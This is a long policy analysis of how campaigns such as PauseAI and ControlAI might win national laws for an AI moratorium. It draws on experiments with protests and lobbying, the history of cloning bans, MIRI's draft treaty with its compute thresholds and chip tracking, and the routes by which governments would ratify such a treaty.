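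The politicians watched two invented television reports about a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. Each report had many versions, which differed in whether the march had 500 people or more than 5,000, whether it had one message or several, whether it stayed calm or ended with broken windows, and whether the organisers had planned another. The politicians then rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how much the issue mattered to them, how far they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act.

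| Feature of the march | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 people instead of 500 | Up by 0.3 to 0.4 on all three |
| One message instead of several | Up by 0.3 to 0.4 on all three |
| Calm instead of disorderly | Agreement up by 0.4; no clear effect on the others |
| More protests planned | No clear effect |

Having all four features instead of none raised agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. The politicians' existing views mattered far more, with predicted agreement ranging from 2.4 for the politician least favourable to asylum seekers to 8.6 for the most favourable. A march with all four features might persuade a wavering politician, but it would not convert an opponent.

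In the divided version of the march, some people called for peace in Syria, and the march was less persuasive even though no Belgian politician opposed that demand. Having a single message increased persuasion about as much as having ten times the crowd, so a federation that enforces a single message may gain more than it loses by turning people away. PauseAI did the opposite at its joint march in London, accepting a less unified message for a larger crowd, half of which came with another group.

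The politicians gave their ratings right after watching, and saying they might act is easy. The study also covers only one issue in one small country. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024), a later experiment with 1,003 Belgian local politicians, found that peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions. Protest size had a narrower effect, mostly on what politicians would raise within their party.

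Real protests also seem to affect what Belgian politicians discuss. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, tracked 25 issues from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations influenced how much attention those issues later received in parliament, government and legislation. As with the freeze, attention was easier to win than policy change.

### When lobbyists brief legislators

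The alternative to chapters is a small staff that explains the subject to legislators. Experiments on this approach are, if anything, more discouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive the lobbyists' information. In four experiments, they found no significant effect on legislators' public support for the lobbyists' proposals.

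The first experiment is the closest to what ControlAI does. A disabled veteran who knew the legislature well met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and explained bills on veterans' affairs. These legislators were no more likely to cosponsor the bills afterwards. When a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about 4 percentage points. So the information was useful, but legislators appear to have discounted it when it came from an advocate.

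The other three experiments used emails and letters about money for colleges and counted how many legislators tweeted their support, which is a weak measure of influence. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not they had heard from the lobbyist.

Camp and colleagues also describe two related experiments. In one, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by meeting the aides in the capitol building.

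ControlAI can point out that nearly half of the undecided British politicians it met went on to sign its statement. But it has no comparison group, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence may already be inclined to worry about it. Still, a legislator probably learns more from a briefing on an unfamiliar subject than from another plea for student aid. The experiments give reason to doubt that briefings alone move votes, but they don't show that ControlAI's meetings were useless.

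The finding about the staffer may be the most practical part of this research. Because legislators trust their staff, an aide who has become worried, like the one in Pittsburgh, could help a campaign more than several meetings with the legislator.

### Mail that a machine could have written

A constituent's letter is informative to a legislator because it took effort to write. Email, which takes little effort to send, had weakened that signal well before language models. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that ten thousand messages now cost about as much to produce as one hundred. Legislators' offices received so many duplicates and form letters that staff had to find new ways to read them.

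AI removes one of the clues that staff relied on, the similarity of copied letters. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators to test whether they could tell AI-written emails from human-written ones. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had written the rest. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

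The experiment measured replies, not votes, and used GPT-3, which writes far worse than today's models. The results suggest that offices could not filter out machine-written mail even then. They do not show that offices have stopped trusting real letters, and there is little direct evidence that they have. But an aide who knows that one person can generate a thousand different letters in an afternoon has good reason to discount all the letters the office receives.

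If so, contact that is hard to fake should become more valuable. An aide can still tell that a constituent is real if they visit the district office or the two have met before. This favours chapters over mailing lists, and counts against the tools PauseAI and ControlAI offer for contacting a politician in about a minute.

### Human cloning, banned without a movement

Dozens of countries now forbid using cloning to make a human baby, though no mass movement marched for these laws. Churches, doctors and ethics committees wanted them. Germany had already banned human cloning in 1990, before Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Japan passed its law in 2000, Australia in 2002, and Canada and France in 2004.

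Britain banned human reproductive cloning in less than three weeks. The ProLife Alliance, a small anti-abortion party, brought a case to the High Court, which ruled on 15 November 2001 that existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Ministers rushed a bill through Parliament, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December. It made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

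The United States never passed a national ban on human cloning, although hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. Scientists, patients' groups and biotechnology companies wanted to keep that research legal. Many senators agreed, others would not accept a narrower ban that allowed it, and the Senate passed nothing. A proposed UN treaty failed over the same dispute, and the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead in 2005.

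Cloning therefore shows that a ban may need little organisation when the public is shocked and nobody is making money from the banned activity. It also shows that agreement disappears quickly once a ban would cover work that somebody values. Almost everybody who builds frontier AI values the work, as do their investors and many of their customers.

### A willing government, a crisis, a low price

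The cloning bans fit four explanations unrelated to how campaigners organise: the government was willing, a shocking event had just happened, the ban cost little, and no strong industry opposed it.

A government's willingness to legislate predicts laws better than anything else in the table, but it is a poor alternative explanation to campaigning, because campaigns aim to make governments willing. British ministers, for example, came to support a climate law only after the Big Ask campaign had won over most MPs and the opposition.

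Crises don't consistently explain which campaigns won. Dolly prompted several cloning laws, ChatGPT helped to bring general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, and Goldstone thought crises explained success among Gamson's groups. But Britain's climate law did not follow any single disaster, and New Zealand's Labour Party made its nuclear-free promise a year before French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour in July 1985, though the sinking may have hardened opinion. Crises can also hurt a cause. The financial crash pushed climate change down the agenda, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five countries to drop the landmine ban.

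Cost and industry opposition are harder to dismiss as explanations. Hungarian industry helped to stop one climate bill and Irish farmers helped to weaken another, while few companies stood to lose much from a ban on landmines. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception, since its rules for general-purpose models survived lobbying by two European developers, but only in a lighter form. Low cost, weak industry opposition and a willing government also tend to occur together, and a dozen cases are too few to separate their effects. A government is more willing to pass a law when it is cheap, and a law is cheap partly because no industry depends on what it forbids.

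Two votes in the US House of Representatives in 1983 allow a rough comparison. The House passed the nuclear freeze resolution and then approved the MX missile, with the same members, districts and local freeze groups involved both times. The groups won when members could vote yes without giving anything up, and lost when opposing the president would have meant giving up a weapon. The comparison is imperfect because voters may have felt less strongly about one missile than about the arms race as a whole.

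## What an AI moratorium would need from national legislatures

Legislators pass laws that impose small burdens more readily than laws that impose large ones, so a campaign for a moratorium needs to know exactly what it would ask them to pass. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a draft treaty detailed enough to show this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles for a halt that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

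Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Some proposals would let one international laboratory continue development above the compute limit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Bilge set that limit at 10^23 calculations per training run, and Miotti and Wasil set it at 10^24. MIRI's draft has no such laboratory, so its members would give up more.

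### Where the law would draw the line

A statute can define the forbidden system by its capabilities or by the compute used to train it. The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses capabilities. It covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability test, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer might therefore learn that it had broken the law only after building the dangerous system.

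Their draft therefore counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors can watch the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone can train without asking.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU's AI Act imposes its duties on the largest models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. The law would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach the proposal's lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, where the ban starts.

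A fixed limit on training compute would become more lenient over time. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a run just under the limit would produce a more capable model every year. To counter this, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more effective, and it lets the head of a new international technical body tighten the thresholds immediately. Such a change could stand for up to thirty days before the United States and China must agree to it. National legislatures would have to either let foreign officials redefine a crime or find a very fast way to copy each change into their own law.

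Compute limits could also fail outright. In a discussion of MIRI's thresholds, one contributor considered the possibility that 10^20 FLOP is enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 27 hours, and no government could realistically police computing on that scale. The draft also assumes that the models available in August 2025 could not do much dangerous AI research by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since, and a statute written now would probably need rules on how companies use their models as well as on training.

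### Registers, inspectors and penalties

The draft agreement would bind governments. Each legislature would have to turn its articles into duties for companies and individuals:

| Subject | What MIRI's draft requires | What a national statute would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The limits above | A criminal offence, and a way to update the numbers |
| Licensing | A report on each monitored run, with its code and data, before it starts | An agency with power to refuse |
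| Chip tracking | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility; 14 days' notice before chips move | A duty on owners to register, search powers and compensation |
| Supply | Tracking of new AI chips from the factory to the data centre | Controls on sales and exports |
| Inspection | Continuous checks on how chips are used, and short-notice visits | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
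| Research | A ban on some work and supervision of other work | A definition that researchers can follow, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Penalties | Sanctions against states and, as a last resort, targeted military action | Fines and prison terms |

Chip tracking would be the largest job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a 16-chip cluster is less than a millionth of the total. Officials could find the biggest data centres from their power use, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate. Existing controls already miss many chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export rules, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

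Inspection would probably cause the biggest fight in Congress. Under the draft, a company in Texas that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The draft mentions that government inspectors already work permanently in American nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses, but none of them reports to the Chinese government.

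A legislature can delay or weaken a treaty when it passes the implementing law, as Congress did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing Act, which lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. MIRI's draft treaty gives members 120 days after it takes effect to find and register every covered cluster. If Congress took 18 months again, the United States would miss that deadline by more than a year. A similar national security exception would give China a good reason to suspect cheating. Campaigners would therefore have to keep lobbying after the treaty vote, when many of their supporters might think they had already won.

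### The countries that matter most

Very few countries could halt frontier AI by changing their own laws. According to the writer Dror Poleg, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

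The supply chain for chips involves a few more countries:

| Place | What it has | What its law could do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most frontier developers and chips; Nvidia, which designs most AI chips | Halt most frontier training directly |
| China | Most of the remaining frontier developers; its own, much smaller chip industry | Halt the nearest competitors |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | Track or stop new chips at the factory |
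| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | Refuse to license sales and servicing |
| South Korea | Two of the main makers of the memory that AI chips need | Track or stop a vital component |
| Japan | Makers of chip-making equipment and materials | Restrict exports |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters | Halt part of one developer's work |

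Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They guess that if both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates are why the draft gives the two countries a veto over every major decision, so other countries' parliaments would be adopting limits they had no vote in setting.

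Neither PauseAI's federation nor ControlAI has put most of its effort into the countries where a statute would stop the most AI training. The federation had no chapters in the United States or Asia in mid-2026, and ControlAI had little more than one employee working on American lawmakers.

### What a law can do in a country without frontier AI

An Irish ban on frontier training would not stop any major training run now, but it could keep developers from moving there once the United States and China had halted. Developers would then have a strong reason to move to any country with cheap power and no limits, and a ban would be easier to pass before one of them arrived with jobs to offer.

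Countries in the chip supply chain can do more. Since 2019 the Netherlands has refused to let ASML send its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, largely because the United States asked it to. A Dutch law could extend that refusal to all buyers, and it could also affect machines already in use, because ASML's engineers service them. This would be a drastic step for a small country to take alone, and the United States, which wants the chips, would presumably retaliate.

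Supply controls would also let companies keep training on the chips they already own. Stopping sales would quickly slow the growth that companies are counting on, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. China would still have its domestic supply, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

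Governments without frontier companies can also bring together those that have them. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began pressing the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement to stop their spread. The General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a non-binding declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Stan reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September 2026 wanted the government to build "a coalition of the willing".

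Third, such a law can serve as an example for other countries, as Britain's Climate Change Act did. A British AI Act would give American campaigners a tested definition and some evidence about enforcement, but it would not change what American companies stood to lose.

### How governments would approve the treaty

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1999, only 48 senators voted for the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

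Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did for the first strategic arms limits with the Soviet Union in 1972. This takes a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, usually 60 votes in the Senate. The same statute could create the offences, registers and inspection powers, which makes this route the better choice for a moratorium. A president can join some agreements without Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016, but Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States from it twice. A president acting alone also could not create the new criminal offences that a halt would need.

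In Britain, only the Commons can block ratification of a treaty. If the Lords alone object, ministers can still ratify it after explaining why. Campaigners would still do better to focus on the implementing Act.

The European Union would take longer. The European Commission would negotiate for the EU, and national governments would approve the result, normally with the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states representing 65 per cent of the population. The European Parliament would also have to consent. Because national security remains a matter for each member state, a treaty with foreign inspectors and sanctions would probably need separate ratification in all 27. That could involve regional parliaments too, as in 2016, when the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Chapters in many countries would therefore be useful to both supporters and opponents of the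 treaty.

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties, but in practice the leaders of the Communist Party decide. They do not tolerate independent groups that campaign against their policies, and foreign organisations must register with the police and usually need an official sponsor. A local chapter therefore could not campaign in China the way PauseAI does in Germany.

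China's leaders could still be swayed by other governments, by Chinese scientists they trust, and by their own fear of losing control of AI. The Standing Committee approved the chemical weapons treaty in December 1996, and China formally joined on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. China may have been waiting for the United States, though the approaching deadline could explain why both joined then. Either way, American campaigners could probably influence China most by getting a credible offer from their own government.

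### Counting to a majority

ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster by May 2026, after about 16 months of recruiting. If half of them were MPs, it had recruited about 46 MPs, or 2.9 a month. A Commons majority is 326 of the 650 seats, so it would need another 280. At the same pace, this would take about eight more years, until mid-2034.

Even that may be optimistic. ControlAI added about five names a month in early 2026 across all the British legislatures it works on, compared with an average of nearly eight since it began. If MPs made up the same share of new names as before, reaching a majority of MPs at this slower pace would take more than twelve years. An election would also set the campaign back, because some supporting MPs would lose their seats or retire. Britain must hold one by August 2029, when ControlAI would have about 160 MPs at the original pace.

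Signatures from 326 MPs, a majority of the House of Commons, would not be enough to pass a British law. ControlAI's statement does not mention a ban, so many who signed it might vote against one. Ministers also control most of the parliamentary timetable and could deny a bill time for debate.

A government that wants a law can move fast. Britain's cloning ban took less than three weeks, and ministers promised a climate law within six weeks of the Conservative leader's endorsement, though most MPs had already signed the campaign's motion. MPs' signatures can help persuade party leaders, but a better measure of progress would be how many ministers, opposition spokespeople and party manifestos support a halt.

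In the United States, party leaders cannot deliver votes so reliably, and a chapter count tells campaigners more. A majority in the House is 218 members, each with a separate district. For the Senate, 60 votes means at least 30 states and 67 votes means at least 34, even if both senators from every one of those states agree. PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states:

| Target | Minimum coverage | PauseAI US in mid-2026 | Shortfall |
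|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 districts | About 50, if each group has its own district | About 168 districts |
| 60 senators | 30 states | 25 states | 5 states |
| 67 senators | 34 states | 25 states | 9 states |

The Senate gap looks small because one group counts as covering a whole state, but a group in Austin would struggle to pressure a senator who represents more than 30 million Texans. These figures are also minimums. Some members will never agree, so a serious campaign would need groups in most of the 435 House districts.

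Citizens' Climate Lobby found that having chapters across the country gives a campaign access to members of Congress but cannot remove a party's reasons to refuse. Such a campaign need not involve huge numbers of people, however. Bergan found in Michigan that about 22 callers per legislator worked as well as 65. If that held in Congress, a campaign could reach 218 House members with roughly 4,800 callers. It would probably hold less well for a bill that threatened the country's most valuable companies.

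### Who goes first?

Legislators have a reasonable argument against passing a moratorium alone, which is that their own companies would lose business while the research continued elsewhere. In most countries, a halt would accomplish little, but in the United States it might delay the research by six months.

A legislature can pass a moratorium law that takes effect only when named countries have joined. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires ratification by 44 named countries, and thirty years later some of them still have not ratified it. Canada passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the test ban, but has left it unused because the treaty never took effect.

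The difference between the two treaties suggests keeping the list short. Every country on it gets a veto, so a moratorium law should probably name only the United States, China and perhaps one or two others. MIRI's draft similarly starts with two members.

Congress's limits on anti-satellite tests in 1985 and nuclear tests in 1992 used the opposite arrangement, in which the halt starts at once and ends if the other side resumes. Moscow had already stopped testing in each case, so the United States was not really going first. Sanders's AI bills rely on domestic conditions instead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The pause in the superintelligence bill would end once a federal regulator had its rules in place, regardless of what China did. That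 bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

A moratorium that takes effect only if other countries join is easier to pass because it requires nothing at first, but it may not mean much for the same reason. Some legislators would vote for it expecting it never to take effect, as Kehler thought many did with the nuclear freeze, then repeal it if China looked ready to sign. Campaigners could reduce this risk by having the chip register, whistleblower protection and inspection agency start immediately. These measures would prepare officials to enforce a halt within 120 days. They also match the first stage described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), in which the United States and China each begin tracking chips at home.

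The wording of the condition matters too. Reagan met the condition Congress had set for anti-satellite tests simply by certifying that he was negotiating in good faith. A moratorium that started when ministers judged other countries to be "making adequate progress" would have the same weakness. Tying the start to a public event, such as the day the last named country ratifies, would be safer.
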